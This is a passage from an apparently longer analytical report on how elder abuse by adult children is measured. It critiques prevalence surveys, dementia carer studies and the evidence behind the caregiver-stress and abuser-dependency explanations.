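A bigger problem is that the researchers counted some serious events as past-year abuse even when the victim could not place them in that year. They argued that people date old events poorly and that the harm often lasts. This seems to have raised the past-year count substantially. Of 94 people who reported physical abuse at any time since turning 60, 93 appear in the past-year count. For major financial abuse, such as theft or a forced signature, 171 of 173 do. Half of the participants were 74 or older, so it is unlikely that nearly all of this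 abuse had happened, or was still going on, in the previous twelve months. If half of the past-year victims were abused only in earlier years, the ratio would be about 12.

People often misquote the ratio. ElderLawAnswers' *Study Finds That Elder Abuse Is More Prevalent Than Previously Thought* gives it as 23.5 unreported cases for every reported one. But the 23.5 should include the reported case, which leaves 22.5 unreported. The law firm KGG Law wrote that only one in 76 victims had reported the abuse, apparently confusing the share of victims who report with the rate of 76 victims per 1,000 older people.

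The ratio also does not show that only one victim in 24 seeks help, because it compares two separate counts and does not track individual victims. A woman may call the police about her son without being included in an agency's count of elder abuse. Hoodline's *City Survey Finds Nearly 15% Of Older New Yorkers Faced Abuse* (2026) describes a New York City survey with about 8,600 responses, in which 14.9% of older people had suffered abuse or crime since turning 60. Of these victims, 51.4% had not reported it to the police, which suggests that nearly half had. The survey included crimes by strangers, which people may report more readily than a theft by a daughter, so the share of victims who report abuse by their children is probably lower.

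The National Elder Abuse Incidence Study of 1998 estimated about five unreported cases for each reported one. It relied on selected observers rather than interviews with older people, and it counted self-neglect as well as abuse by others. The true ratio of unreported to reported abuse by others could therefore be several times smaller than 24 to 1, and most victims would still get no help from any agency.

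### Parents whom surveys miss

The New York interviewers began by asking for the person's marital status, date of birth and age. They excluded anyone who could not answer, which removed many people with dementia. The survey also left out people in care homes and people without a telephone. *Prevalence of and Risk Factors for Elder Abuse and Neglect* (2015), a later article on the same survey, notes that participants had to speak English or Spanish. About a quarter of the eligible people the interviewers reached, 1,368 in all, refused to take part.

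When illness or a language problem prevented an interview, the interviewer asked whoever was on the line to answer instead, or to suggest someone else in regular contact with the older person. In 156 cases, someone answered on the older person's behalf. That could be a son who leaves his mother without meals, and he would have reason to say she was well looked after. Including these interviews made little difference to the results, but there were too few to show whether such answers are reliable.

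An abuser may also be listening to the interview, and an interviewer on the telephone cannot see who else is in the room. Face-to-face interviews offer more privacy. *Elder Mistreatment and its Subtypes across Different Sociodemographic and Socioeconomic Groups* (Chen and Dong, 2015) used a survey of 3,159 older Chinese people in Chicago, in which interviewers spoke to each participant in a private part of the home. Even then, a daughter who lives there may ask her father afterward what he said.

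Some parents would not disclose abuse even in private. Nițulescu and colleagues suggest that parents may hide it because they fear stigma or depend on the abuser. A mother may also feel that her son's behavior reflects on how she raised him, or fear that the police will arrest him.

### Comparing answers with known cases

One way to test a survey is to give it to people whom an agency has already identified as victims. Branch (2008), in *Florida Elder Abuse Survey*, did this with clients of services for older people. Of 56 known victims who agreed to be contacted, 15 failed a test of mental ability, so an ordinary survey would have excluded them. The researchers interviewed 26 others, and 17 of them reported abuse. Of the 69 clients they interviewed who received services for other reasons, nine reported abuse.

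Branch argued that the nine missed victims and the nine apparent false alarms would cancel out in a national survey. They cancel in this sample only because known victims made up more than a quarter of it. Suppose that 4% of a population suffer abuse and that the questions work exactly as they did in Florida:

- Victims who report abuse: 4% × 17/26 = 2.6%
- Others who report abuse: 96% × 9/69 = 12.5%
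- Measured rate: 15.1%

The survey's estimate would be nearly four times the true rate, even though it missed a third of the victims. This calculation probably overstates the error, because some of the nine clients may have been real victims whom no agency had found. But when abuse is uncommon, even a small rate of false alarms among people who weren't abused can produce more false reports than there are victims who stay silent.

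The New York researchers tried their questions on ten known victims, and nine reported at least one kind of abuse. The tenth had some cognitive impairment. These results and Branch's may overstate how readily victims disclose abuse, because the abuse in every case was already known. Someone who has kept a son's violence secret for years is probably less likely to tell a stranger about it.

Another check is to ask the carers. According to *Unmasking Elder Abuse*, a Spanish study found that 1.5% of dependent older people reported abuse, while 4.6% of people caring for dependent older people admitted to mistreating them during the year, as did 5.7% of those caring for the most dependent. Carers can answer for people with dementia who cannot take part in a survey, which may explain some of the difference. Carers may also admit to shouting that the parent would not call abuse. Still, the threefold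 gap suggests that surveys of dependent parents can miss a lot of abuse.

### When surveys count too much

The New York survey counted a single push or slap by a trusted person as physical abuse, even if the victim thought it was minor. It counted a single threat to hit someone or throw something as emotional abuse, so a father whose daughter once threatened to throw a plate at him during an argument would count as a victim.

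The survey applied a much stricter threshold to insults. When interviewers asked about any time since the age of 60, 345 people reported emotional abuse. The past-year count, which applied the strict threshold, included only 68, a fall of 80%. Most of this fall probably came from the threshold rather than the shorter period, because the counts of physical and major financial abuse, which had no such threshold, barely changed between the two periods.

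A 1988 survey in Boston, which Branch reviews, counted psychological abuse only if it occurred at least ten times in a year, as did the British survey of 2006. The Boston survey found that 3.2% of people aged 65 and over had suffered some form of abuse. That total mixes two periods, because it also includes any physical violence since the age of 65, and it excludes financial abuse.

Past-year and lifetime questions can produce very different rates. In New York, 14.1% of people had suffered abuse since turning 60, compared with 7.6% in the past year. For someone aged 85, the longer question covers 25 years and may include an incident from long before they became dependent on anyone. The studies in *Global Review of Elder Mistreatment Research* use both kinds of question, and most often a questionnaire the researchers wrote themselves, so their rates are hard to compare.

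Some positive answers do not describe elder abuse. In Florida, four professionals read respondents' descriptions of what had happened for each of 104 positive answers. They agreed that 14 were definitely not elder abuse, mostly because the other person was not a carer or someone in a position of trust.

A strict threshold has a drawback too, because it excludes milder mistreatment that may still do harm. Zheng, Bergren and Dong (2019), in *ELDER MISTREATMENT SUBTYPES AND ANXIETY*, used the Chicago survey to compare loose and strict definitions. The odds of having symptoms of anxiety were 1.94 times as high among victims as among other people under the loosest definition, but only 1.39 times as high under the strictest. A strict definition moves people with milder experiences into the comparison group, which narrows the gap if they are anxious too, so the lower figure does not mean that mild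 abuse is worse than severe abuse. Anxious people may also be more likely to remember an insult.

### New cases over ten years

For *Estimated Incidence and Factors Associated With Risk of Elder Mistreatment* (2021), Burnes, Hancock and colleagues interviewed 628 people from the New York sample again in 2019. Of those who had reported no abuse at the first interview, 11.4% had become victims over the ten years (confidence interval 8.8% to 14.3%). Financial abuse was the most common kind (8.5%), followed by emotional abuse (4.1%), physical abuse (2.3%) and neglect (1.0%).

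This is much lower than the past-year rate from 2009 might suggest. If 7.6% of people who had never suffered abuse became victims each year, the share after ten years would be

1 − (1 − 0.076)^10 = 55%

The observed 11.4% works out to about 1.2% a year. One reason for the difference is that abuse often continues for years, so many past-year victims in 2009 were not new ones. People may also forget an incident from eight years ago. But the difference also fits the evidence that the 2009 count included older events.

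Only 10% of the people Burnes and colleagues reached had rated their health as poor at the first interview, compared with 27% of those who did not take part again. People who reported poor health in 2009 had 2.9 times the odds of becoming victims. Needing help with more daily tasks did not measurably raise the risk, but hardly any of these participants needed help at the start, so this is weak evidence about dependent parents. People who went from living with others to living alone had 2.7 times the odds of new financial abuse, although the confidence interval is wide (1.01 to 7.21). Some may have lost a husband or wife who used to watch the accounts.

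### How far the excluded could move the total

The effect of leaving people out depends on how many there are and how often they suffer abuse:

total rate = (1 − excluded share) × survey rate + excluded share × rate among the excluded

The follow-up indicates how large the excluded group can be. Of 2,964 people who had agreed to a second interview, 946 had died. Another 602 lived in nursing homes or were physically unable to take part and had nobody to answer for them. That is 30% of the 2,018 not recorded as dead, all of whom would have been about 70 or older. The share would be smaller among everyone over 60, and the table uses an assumed 10%.

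The rates among people the surveys exclude are also assumptions. The low rate, 5%, applies if nursing homes and frequent visitors protect people. The high rate, 50%, is within the range that *Global Review of Elder Mistreatment Research* gives for people with dementia. The survey rate is New York's 7.6%.

| Share of older people excluded | Total if 5% of the excluded suffer abuse (assumed) | Total if 50% do (assumed) |
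|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.3% | 11.8% |
| 20% | 7.1% | 16.1% |
| 30% | 6.8% | 20.3% |

The total hardly changes under the low assumption but can more than double under the high one. Errors in the survey rate also affect it. If half of New York's reported past-year victims had been mistreated only in earlier years, the starting rate would be 3.8%, and with a tenth of people excluded, the total would be between 3.9% and 8.4%.

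Not all abuse of the excluded group comes from their children. A study of New York nursing homes, cited in the same review, found that 20.2% of residents had been mistreated by another resident. The assumed rates for abuse by children should therefore be lower. The estimate that 2.8% of older people are mistreated by a child can be adjusted in the same way, again assuming that a tenth were excluded. The total is then 2.7% if the rate among the excluded is 2%, and 4.5% if it is 20%.

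## Clinical studies: parents with dementia

Ordinary surveys leave out most people with advanced dementia, and a child's power over these parents is the hardest to challenge. A mother with severe memory loss may not notice that she has missed lunch, and by evening she may have forgotten that her son screamed at her at noon. She also can't phone her sister to complain. Researchers who study such parents therefore usually question the carer, who might be the one harming them.

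Carers admit to a good deal of abuse. Studies have often found rates of abuse of around 50% among people with dementia, according to *REAGERA-dementia*, the plan for a Swedish study of screening questions. *Prevalence and Risk of Abuse among Community-Dwelling Older People with Functional Dependence* gives a much lower average of 26% for people who need help with basic tasks, but that figure is based only on victims' own answers. Rogers, Storey and Galloway (2023), in *Elder Mistreatment and Dementia*, cite a review in which the rates for people with dementia living at home ranged from 0.3% to 78.4% across studies.

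### How the question changes the answer

The best-known study appeared in the medical journal BMJ in 2009. Claudia Cooper, a psychiatrist at University College London, and five colleagues interviewed 220 family carers in London and Essex. Each carer spent at least four hours a week looking after someone with dementia who lived at home and had just come to a community mental health team.

The carers filled in the Modified Conflict Tactics Scale, which has ten items. Five are psychological, such as screaming at the person or threatening to send them to a care home. The other five are physical, such as withholding food, slapping or shaking, though one of these is only the carer's fear that they might hit the person. Carers rate how often each item happened in the past three months, from 0 (never) to 4 (all the time). A score of 2 (sometimes) or more on any item meets the scale's cut-off for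 significant abuse.

According to HealthDay, a medical news service, 115 of the 220 carers (52%) admitted some abusive behavior, and 74 (34%) scored above the cut-off. Screaming or yelling was the most common (26%), followed by insults or swearing (18%), while 4.4% had threatened to send the person they cared for to a nursing home. Three carers reported physical abuse.

The share of carers who count as abusers depends heavily on the definition researchers use. In *The sensitivity and specificity of the Modified Conflict Tactics Scale*, Cooper, Maxmin and colleagues applied three definitions to the same 220 carers. The usual cut-off classed 34% as abusers, and criteria associated with the 1988 Boston survey classed 21% as abusers. A panel of experts judged that only 15 carers, or 6.8%, had described behavior that might worry a clinician.

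Wording probably matters as much. Many people will admit to having shouted, but few would say they "mistreat" someone, which may be why only 4.6% of the Spanish carers in *Unmasking Elder Abuse* did.

Anonymity should also make people more candid. The London carers knew who was interviewing them, and their information sheet warned that the researchers "cannot keep it a secret if anyone is being seriously harmed." A daughter who had hit her father had a strong reason to score that item zero. *Abusive episodes among home-dwelling persons with dementia and their informal caregivers* (Steinsheim, Saga and colleagues, 2022) used an anonymous paper questionnaire in Norway. Of the carers who answered, 66% admitted at least one abusive act in the past year. Comparing the two studies can't isolate the effect of anonymity, because the Norwegian form also covered a longer period, listed 27 acts rather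 than ten and counted a single occurrence of any of them. The Norwegian answers were also collected in 2021, when the pandemic had cut the help that families received.

Researchers can also look beyond what the carer tells them. For *Screening for abuse and neglect of people with dementia*, Wiglesworth, Mosqueda and colleagues (2010) visited 129 people with dementia and their carers at home in California and collected evidence about the previous year. An expert panel then decided, using criteria fixed in advance, whether psychological abuse, physical abuse or neglect had occurred. It found mistreatment in 47.3% of the pairs. That is seven times the share that worried the London panel, but the London experts picked out the cases that called for concern, whereas the Californian panel counted any mistreatment over a whole year, including neglect.

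### Adult children compared with spouses

Most of these totals mix sons and daughters with husbands and wives. The Norwegian study is the most useful exception.

| Carer's relationship to the person with dementia | Any abusive act in the past year | Psychological | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spouse or partner | 77.2% | 74.8% | 14.9% |
| Adult child | 50.0% | 45.6% | 0.6% |

The last figure is one child out of 171. With a sample that size, the true rate could be about 3%, which is still far below the rate for spouses. The physical acts that carers admitted were mostly the milder ones. Across all carers, 6.3% had pushed, grabbed or pinched the person they cared for, and 1.3% had beaten them.

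Children may look gentler than spouses largely because most of them don't live with the parent they care for. The sample included 338 spouses or partners, and 348 carers in total lived with the person they looked after, so very few of the children can have lived with their parent.

Children who live with a parent appear to behave much worse. *Alcohol Use and Abusive or Neglectful Behaviors Among Family Caregivers* (2025) followed 453 American carers, all of whom lived with a relative who had dementia or milder memory problems. They answered questions about the previous day every day for 21 days, and 341 of them (75.3%) reported at least one abusive or neglectful act.

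The published total isn't split by relationship, but 317 of the carers were looking after a parent, parent-in-law or stepparent. Even if all the other 136 did something abusive or neglectful during the three weeks, at least 205 of the 317 must have too. That is 65%, compared with half of the Norwegian children in a year. Some of the difference arises because daily questions catch small incidents that people forget by the end of a year. Sharing a home probably explains some of it too.

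### Whether abuse increases as memory fails

If parents are at greater risk when they can't report what happens to them, abuse should become more common as dementia advances. Researchers can test this by returning to the same families. For *Family carers' distress and abusive behaviour*, Cooper, Blanchard and colleagues (2010) contacted the London and Essex carers again after a year. Of the 131 who replied, just over half were looking after a parent.

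The share of carers who reported any abusive behavior rose from 48.1% to 61.8%. The share above the cut-off rose only from 31.5% to 34.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the increase therefore seems to have been in abusive acts that carers committed only rarely. Nearly all the carers answered in an interview the first time and by post the second, and Cooper and colleagues think they may have been more willing to disclose abuse by post. Children's scores changed about as much as spouses' did.

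The follow-up gives little support to the idea that failing memory causes the increase. The person's score on a memory test at the start was almost unrelated to later changes in the carer's behavior (a correlation of −0.04). But the researchers did not repeat the memory test, so they couldn't check whether carers behaved worse where memory had declined fastest.

Studies that compare stages of dementia are small. In *Psychological resilience as a mediator between caring attitudes and abuse risk*, which covered 133 Chinese carers, the stage of the disease accounted for about 6% of the variation in abuse risk. *Relation among Caregivers' Burden, Abuse and Behavioural Disorder in People with Dementia* found that aggression, irritability and lack of inhibition were associated with abuse in the middle stage. The two likely causes of abuse would produce different patterns across the stages. If carers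 behave badly because the parent can't tell anyone, abuse should be worst in the late stage, when many parents can barely speak, but if they are reacting to difficult behavior, it should be worst while the parent can still argue, wander and hit. The middle-stage finding fits a reaction to difficult behavior somewhat better, though a small study without a follow-up is weak evidence.

The 66% figure for Norwegian carers can't be compared with the 5% to 7% of older Norwegians without dementia who report abuse, because the first comes from carers and the second from possible victims. Steinsheim and colleagues cite British and American research that does use comparable figures for people with and without cognitive impairment. It found a higher risk of abuse among those with impairment, but the size of the increase is uncertain, as their odds of abuse were between 1.2 and 6.24 times as high. If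 15% of people without impairment suffer abuse, those odds would mean that between 17% and 52% of people with impairment do.

Rogers and colleagues studied three years of calls to a British charity's advice line. They matched 299 alleged victims with dementia to 299 without it by sex and relationship to the alleged abuser, who was the victim's child in 59% of cases. Callers reported psychological abuse about equally often in both groups. The clearest difference was that they reported financial exploitation more often for people with dementia. Because everyone in the sample was an alleged victim, the study can compare kinds of abuse but can't show whether people with dementia are abused more often.

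### Aggression, long hours and a shared home

Dementia can make a gentle parent aggressive. A father who no longer recognizes his daughter may take her for an intruder and punch her as she tries to undress him. In a Norwegian study, 35% of carers had faced aggression, mostly verbal, from the person they looked after. Of those who had faced psychological aggression, 88% admitted psychological abuse of their own, compared with 50% of the rest. Of those who had faced physical aggression, 27.5% admitted a physical act, compared with 8% of the rest. Some of these acts may have been self-defense, since a son who grabs his father's wrist to stop a blow would have to report grabbing on the questionnaire.

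In California, aggression by the person with dementia was the best single pointer to mistreatment. Wiglesworth and colleagues report that it picked out 75.4% of the mistreated and wrongly flagged 29.4% of the others. In numbers of people, that is 46 mistreated out of 66 who were aggressive, and 15 out of 63 who were not:

46 ÷ 66 = 70%, and 15 ÷ 63 = 24%

Neither study can show whether the parent or the carer became aggressive first, because rough handling can also make a frightened parent lash out. Yan (2014), in *Abuse of Older Persons with Dementia by Family Caregivers*, came closer by interviewing 149 carers in Hong Kong twice, six months apart. Carers whose relatives were more agitated were more likely to abuse them later, verbally and physically, even after Yan accounted for earlier abuse. The carers' burnout did not explain the link. However, the strongest predictor of abuse at the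 second interview was abuse at the first, which suggests that abuse had become a habit for some carers.

More time with the person is also associated with more abuse. In *The determinants of family carers' abusive behaviour to people with dementia*, an analysis of the same 220 carers in London and Essex, those who spent more hours caring reported more abuse. In Hong Kong, carers who lived with the person on more days reported more verbal abuse. Time together may not be harmful in itself. In *Risk and Protective Factors for Abuse and Neglect in Daily Caregiving*, Yefimova, Pickering and colleagues (2019) compared 831 days across 50 live-in carers and found that a disrupted routine raised the risk, but did not find that a full day together did. People who give long hours also tend to look after those who are most ill, and an adult child often moves in with a parent because the parent can no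 longer be left alone.

### Does restraint hold when nobody can tell?

These studies don't establish that people behave worse once a relative can't report them, though they can be read that way. Half or more of the carers admit to treating a confused relative in ways they would presumably not want a doctor to see. But no study here put the same questions to carers of parents with sound memories, and those parents may get shouted at just as often. Many of the parents with dementia could also still complain. The people in the London follow-up scored 19 out of 30 on average in the memory test, and many people with that score can still tell a visitor that their son yelled at them.

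Carers also gain nothing by shouting when there are no witnesses, and Cooper told HealthDay that most carers wished it hadn't happened, so the timing looks more like lost temper than calculation. Pickering, Yefimova and Maxwell (2019) found in *Co-occurrence of Abuse and Neglect as Reported by Dementia Family Caregivers* that the circumstances of the day explained more of the variation than the carer's character did. Bennett, Browning and colleagues (2024) found in *Caregiver Physical Health and Risk of Abuse and Neglect* that the odds of physical aggression among the 453 American carers were 23% lower on days when they were happier than usual with their sleep.

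Neglect is better evidence of carers taking advantage, because skipping a wash or a meal saves work and a parent who forgets it won't report it. Only 6.5% of the Norwegian carers admitted any neglect, but a third to three-quarters of them marked each question about it "not applicable." *The Role of Appraisal in Caregiver Characteristics Associated with Elder Neglect* (Batista-Malat, Gassoumis and colleagues, 2024) found that 19.6% of 92 Californian carers, nearly half of whom looked after a parent, reported a neglectful act in the past year. Not all neglect is deliberate, since an exhausted daughter can forget to give a pill.

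The opposite reading is that most children restrain themselves, because even those with near-total power over a confused parent seldom hit them. The London figure of three in 220 is weak support for this, given the warning about confidentiality. The Norwegian figure is stronger support, because spouses admitted physical acts on the same anonymous form 25 times as often as children did, which shows that some carers were willing to admit them there. It is weaker evidence about children who live with a parent. Steinsheim and colleagues review earlier studies that found rates of physical abuse between 4% and 20%, and the 20% came from a study limited to carers who lived with the person.

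In London and Essex, carers who had more paid help at home at the start became less abusive over the following year than those who had less. The help may have reduced abuse by giving carers a rest, and visiting care workers may also have deterred it because they could notice signs such as bruises. Cooper and colleagues could not separate the two effects. It's also possible that the most difficult patients refused home help and wore their carers down.

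All of these results come from carers who agreed to answer. In the BMJ study, 99 of the 319 eligible carers refused or could not be reached. The true share above the cut-off could therefore be anywhere from 23%, if none of them were above it, to 54%, if all of them were. The figure for violence is even less reliable. If one in ten of the missing carers had hit or shaken the person they looked after, the rate would have been about 4%, three times what the researchers found. In Norway, nearly two-thirds of the carers who received the questionnaire never returned it, and Steinsheim and colleagues suspect that health workers avoided giving it to those under the greatest strain. A son who cares for his mother at home and never takes her to a clinic would not have received one.

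## Comparisons of abusers and other carers: stress or dependence

Two explanations of why adult children mistreat their parents have competed since the 1980s. According to the caregiver stress explanation, a parent's needs wear down a well-meaning carer until the carer loses control or stops coping. According to the abuser dependency explanation, the abuse comes from adult children who cannot support themselves and rely on the parent for money or a home. They lead to different predictions:

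| | If stress causes abuse | If the abuser's dependence causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | Frailer than other parents | Often no frailer than other parents |
| Abusers | Much like other carers, but with more to do | More often jobless, addicted, mentally ill or living on the parent's money |
| More hours of care | More abuse | Little difference |

To test these predictions, researchers have to compare abusive families with non-abusive ones. Many people over 80 have some disability, so a study of victims alone will find many who are frail even if frailty is unrelated to the abuse.

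### From the stress view to the first comparisons

*Dependency, Stress, and Violence Between Middle-Aged Care Givers and Their Elderly Parents* (Steinmetz, 1983) gave an influential early account of the stress view. Steinmetz interviewed 77 adult children caring for 103 dependent parents. Most of the carers were women who were themselves growing older. About 10% had used violence, usually after trying other approaches, and 18% had faced violence from a parent. Most parents (71%) used withdrawal, manipulation or guilt to get their way.

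The interviews show how hard life can be in households where a parent depends on a child. But every parent in the study was dependent, so it could not show whether dependent parents suffer more violence than independent ones.

*Dangers of Dependency* (Pillemer, 1985) compared physically abused older people with others who had not been abused. It found that the victims were no more dependent than the others, but were more likely to be supporting the relative who hit them.

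Those results covered only physical abuse. A larger comparison drew on the Boston survey of a random sample of 1,911 people, which put the prevalence of abuse at 3.2%. *Correlates of Elder Abuse* (Finkelhor and Pillemer, 1987) compared 46 victims of violence, neglect or frequent verbal abuse with 216 people who reported none of these. Victims described their abuser, and the others described a close relative.

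| | Victims and their abusers | Other older people and their relatives |
|---|---|---|
| Relative has ever been arrested | 20% | 3% |
| Relative has been in a psychiatric hospital | 20% | 3% |
| Relative has a drinking problem | 9% | 2% |
| Relative depends on the older person for transportation | 36% | 11% |
| Older person needs help with shopping | 23% | 25% |
| Older person depends on the relative for cooking and cleaning | 42% | 47% |

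The abusers differed sharply from the other relatives, while the victims were about as able as other older people. Pillemer and Finkelhor (1989) concluded in *Causes of elder abuse* that the evidence supported problems in the abuser, more than the burden of care, as the explanation for abuse.

One difficulty is that 63% of the victims described a husband or wife, compared with 27% of the other participants. The researchers therefore also analyzed relatives other than spouses separately, and nearly all of these were sons and daughters. They calculated how well each factor distinguished abusers from other relatives when all the factors were considered together, with a larger number meaning a stronger contribution:

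- the relative's dependence on the older person: 0.66
- the relative's history of violence, arrest, mental illness, addiction or poor health: 0.57
- recent upheavals in the relative's life, such as a death or a lost job: 0.42
- the older person's disability: 0.27
- the older person's dependence on the relative: 0.19
- the older person's recent illness: 0.11

Stress thus did matter, but a lost job or a death in the family mattered more than the parent's needs did.

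The evidence about children is limited, because only about 17 of the 46 victims had an abuser who was not their spouse. Very few people in either group needed help with washing, so we can learn little from the sample about sons and daughters who provide heavy care. The survey also left out financial abuse, the type that a child short of money has the most obvious reason to commit. The victims themselves described their abusers. A mother whose son has hit her may be more likely than other mothers to call him disturbed, although she is less likely to be wrong about whether he has been arrested.

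### Drinking, illness and lost work

*Abuse of Elderly People by Their Carers* (Homer and Gilleard, 1990) studied British patients referred for respite care, short stays that give the carer a rest. Unlike most people in the Boston survey, these patients needed a lot of help. The carer's drinking was the strongest risk factor for physical abuse, and the patient's level of disability was not significantly associated with abuse.

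*Alcohol Use and Abusive or Neglectful Behaviors Among Family Caregivers*, an American study, followed 453 dementia carers for 21 days. On days when they drank, carers had 2.3 times the odds of physical aggression and 1.7 times the odds of neglect. Those whose drinking was hazardous at the start of the study also had higher odds of neglect and verbal aggression throughout. But each diary entry covered 24 hours, so the entries don't show whether carers drank before or after the mistreatment. A bad day could also lead to both the drinking and the mistreatment, which would fit the stress explanation.

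Many abusers have problems of this kind. Victims of physical abuse in the large American telephone survey said that half of their abusers had been drinking or using drugs at the time, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Perpetrators of Elder Abuse*. Three in ten had a history of mental illness, and over a third were unemployed. However, more than half of these abusers were spouses or partners, and some of the unemployed may have been past working age.

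A review limited to sons and daughters, *Violence Against Parents by Adult Children* (Klun, Bučar Ručman and Frangež, 2024), had similar findings. It identified 39 studies published since 1990. In one set of 204 American cases, 32% of the abusive sons and 25% of the abusive daughters were unemployed. In a Japanese survey of parents whose adult child had schizophrenia, 34.8% had experienced physical violence from that child in the past year.

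The review's evidence is weaker than the number of studies suggests, because only about 5% of them used representative samples. Several studies recruited parents because their child was ill. Such studies can show that these parents face a high risk, but not what share of all violence against parents is by children who are ill.

A Korean survey of 2,974 adult children is an exception because it used a random sample. It found that 8.7% had been psychologically violent toward a parent. Among married children, those who were violent earned less on average, which fits the dependency explanation, though low pay isn't the same as living off a parent. Married daughters were more than twice as likely to be violent as married sons. Klun and colleagues report that the researchers linked this to daughters' larger role in supporting parents, which fits the stress explanation better.

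Financial dependence is also less common among abusers than the theory might suggest. The US National Center on Elder Abuse (NCEA), which summarizes research for professionals, reports in *Perpetrator Identity and Poly-victimization* that about a third of abusers depend on the victim for money and more than half live with the victim. A shared home could explain part of the link between dependence and abuse. A son who loses his job and moves in with his mother becomes dependent on her, but he also starts seeing her every day, which gives them more occasions to quarrel.

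### Whether frailer parents suffer more abuse

*Prevalence and Risk of Abuse among Community-Dwelling Older People with Functional Dependence*, published in March 2026, found that people who needed help with basic tasks had 1.53 times the odds of abuse. The comparisons of the 1980s, by contrast, suggested that a parent's frailty makes little difference to the risk of abuse.

The two results can be reconciled, because the Boston sample was too small to detect a difference of that size. If 20% of people who have not been abused need help, odds 1.53 times as high mean that about 28% of victims need it. Among 46 victims, that is about 13 people instead of 9, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

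The link between dependence and abuse also seems to vary with a country's income. Nearly all the studies that compared people who needed help with basic tasks to people who didn't came from middle-income countries. The one from a high-income country found almost no difference, with 1.03 times the odds of abuse for those who needed help. But in the Canadian study that followed people over time, those whose abilities declined between interviews had 1.46 times the odds of abuse, so the link isn't confined to poorer countries.

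A higher risk among frail parents does not prove that stress is the cause. The 2026 review found that dependent people had about 1.9 times the odds of both physical abuse and financial abuse. Exhaustion might explain the physical abuse, but it is a poor explanation for the financial abuse. A parent who can't get to the bank is easier to steal from, even if the carer isn't exhausted. If stress were the cause, abuse should also be more common among parents who need more help. The review found abuse among 29.3% of people with moderate needs and 32.7% of those with severe needs, but both estimates are too uncertain to show a trend.

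Klun and colleagues cite interviews with 104 American adult children which suggested that violence was more closely related to how stressful the children found the care than to how much they gave. This could mean that stress causes abuse, but that the amount of care is a poor measure of stress. It could also mean that children who resent a parent find any amount of care stressful.

### Different abusers and different kinds of abuse

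The dispute looks less like a choice between two theories once researchers sort abusers by type. DeLiema and Dayton, in *The Stressed Caregiver Versus the Bad Apple*, describe a study of 337 people whom Illinois adult protective services had confirmed as abusers. Caseworkers recorded nine traits for each one, such as trouble keeping a job, a drinking problem, and whether the person helped with the victim's care. A statistical method then grouped abusers with similar traits:

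- "Caregivers" gave practical and emotional support and had few of the harmful traits.
- "Temperamental" abusers lost their temper and gave little help.
- "Dependent caregivers" gave some help but relied on the victim for money and had trouble keeping a job.
- "Dangerous" abusers had most of the harmful traits, including trouble with the law, and gave little help.

The table shows how many abusers belonged to each type, the share who were the victim's children, and the share who had committed each kind of abuse.

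| Type | Number | Adult children | Neglect | Emotional | Physical | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caregivers | 129 | 50% | 52% | 22% | 8% | 49% |
| Temperamental | 88 | 38% | 22% | 66% | 29% | 40% |
| Dependent caregivers | 35 | 71% | 37% | 40% | 14% | 74% |
| Dangerous | 84 | 62% | 23% | 74% | 37% | 58% |

These figures imply that about 175 of the abusers were sons or daughters. Of these, about 37% were caregivers, 30% were dangerous, 19% were temperamental and 14% were dependent caregivers. So neither explanation describes most of the abusive sons and daughters.

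The caregivers look most like the carers in the stress explanation. Their victims were the oldest, at 79 on average, and the most common harm was neglect. But exhaustion was not one of the nine traits, and a son may also neglect his mother because he doesn't know how to care for her. Nearly half of the caregivers had also exploited the victim financially, which is hard to explain by stress. Dayton, a former head of a protective services office in Ohio, suggests that some carers feel entitled to a reward and start by taking something small, such as a piece of jewelry.

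The victims of dangerous abusers were younger, averaging 73, and the abuse was more often emotional or physical. This fits the dependency explanation much better. All the cases came from agency files, so the split between types may be quite different among unreported families.

Other research also links the burden of care more clearly to neglect than to violence. *Family caregiver mistreatment of the elderly* covers 829 carers of dependent relatives in and around Barcelona, most of whom lived with the person they looked after. Carers who felt more burdened were at higher risk of neglecting the person, but not of abusing them physically or psychologically, according to *Theoretical approaches to elder abuse*, a review of tests of each theory.

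The evidence linking carers' stress to shouting is mixed. *Contextual Factors Associated with Abuse of Home-Dwelling Persons with Dementia* found that the Norwegian dementia carers with a heavier burden were more likely to admit psychological abuse. In Hong Kong, however, burnout did not explain the link between a relative's agitation and later abuse. Being shouted at or hit may provoke carers whether or not they are worn out.

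Addiction seems to be most closely linked to theft. *Elder Abuse and the Opioid Crisis* (Roberto and Teaster, 2019) found that financial exploitation was the most common kind of abuse in 40 confirmed Kentucky cases in which the abuser used opioids or related drugs. *Exploring Elder Financial Exploitation Victimization* found that in Texas, drinking and drug use by people around the victim were among the best predictors of financial exploitation that occurred alongside other abuse.

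Theft without any other abuse fits neither explanation well. *Elder abuse vulnerability and risk factors* (Fraga Dominguez, Ozguler and colleagues, 2021) examined 1,238 cases from a British charity's helpline, 585 of which involved only financial abuse. In those cases, victims and abusers had the fewest known risk factors, such as poor health, addiction or dependence on each other. This may partly reflect what callers knew, since a caller who notices a strange bank transfer may not know whether the victim's son drinks. But *How Case Characteristics Differ Across Four Types of Elder Maltreatment* (Jackson and Hafemeister, 2014) found a similar divide in protective services cases. Victims who suffered only theft tended to live alone and be unaware of the theft. When theft occurred alongside violence or neglect, victim and abuser tended to depend on each other.

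### Whether abused children repay their parents

Another explanation is that children who hurt a parent are retaliating for what the parent once did to them. Klun and colleagues list this among the myths about violence against parents, but the studies they review disagree. One small American study compared adults who had abused an elderly parent with parents who had abused a child. The abusive parents reported more serious violence in their own childhoods, which suggests that a violent upbringing explains child abuse better than it explains abuse of parents.

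A more recent study of 548 Chinese American adult children found that those who had been mistreated in childhood were more likely to be at risk of abusing a parent. However, its screening questions classed nearly 60% of all participants as at risk, a group that must have included many people who would never abuse anyone.

NCEA reports that almost half of abusers describe violence in early childhood. That sounds like strong support for repayment, but it says little about what most abused children do. Suppose that 2% of adult children mistreat a parent in a given year, that a fifth of all children suffered abuse, and that those who did are three times as likely as the rest to mistreat a parent. If x is the rate among children who did not suffer abuse, then

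0.8x + 0.2 × 3x = 2%, so x = 1.4%

Adult children who had been abused would make up 43% of the abusers, close to NCEA's figure, but only 4.3% of them would mistreat a parent that year.

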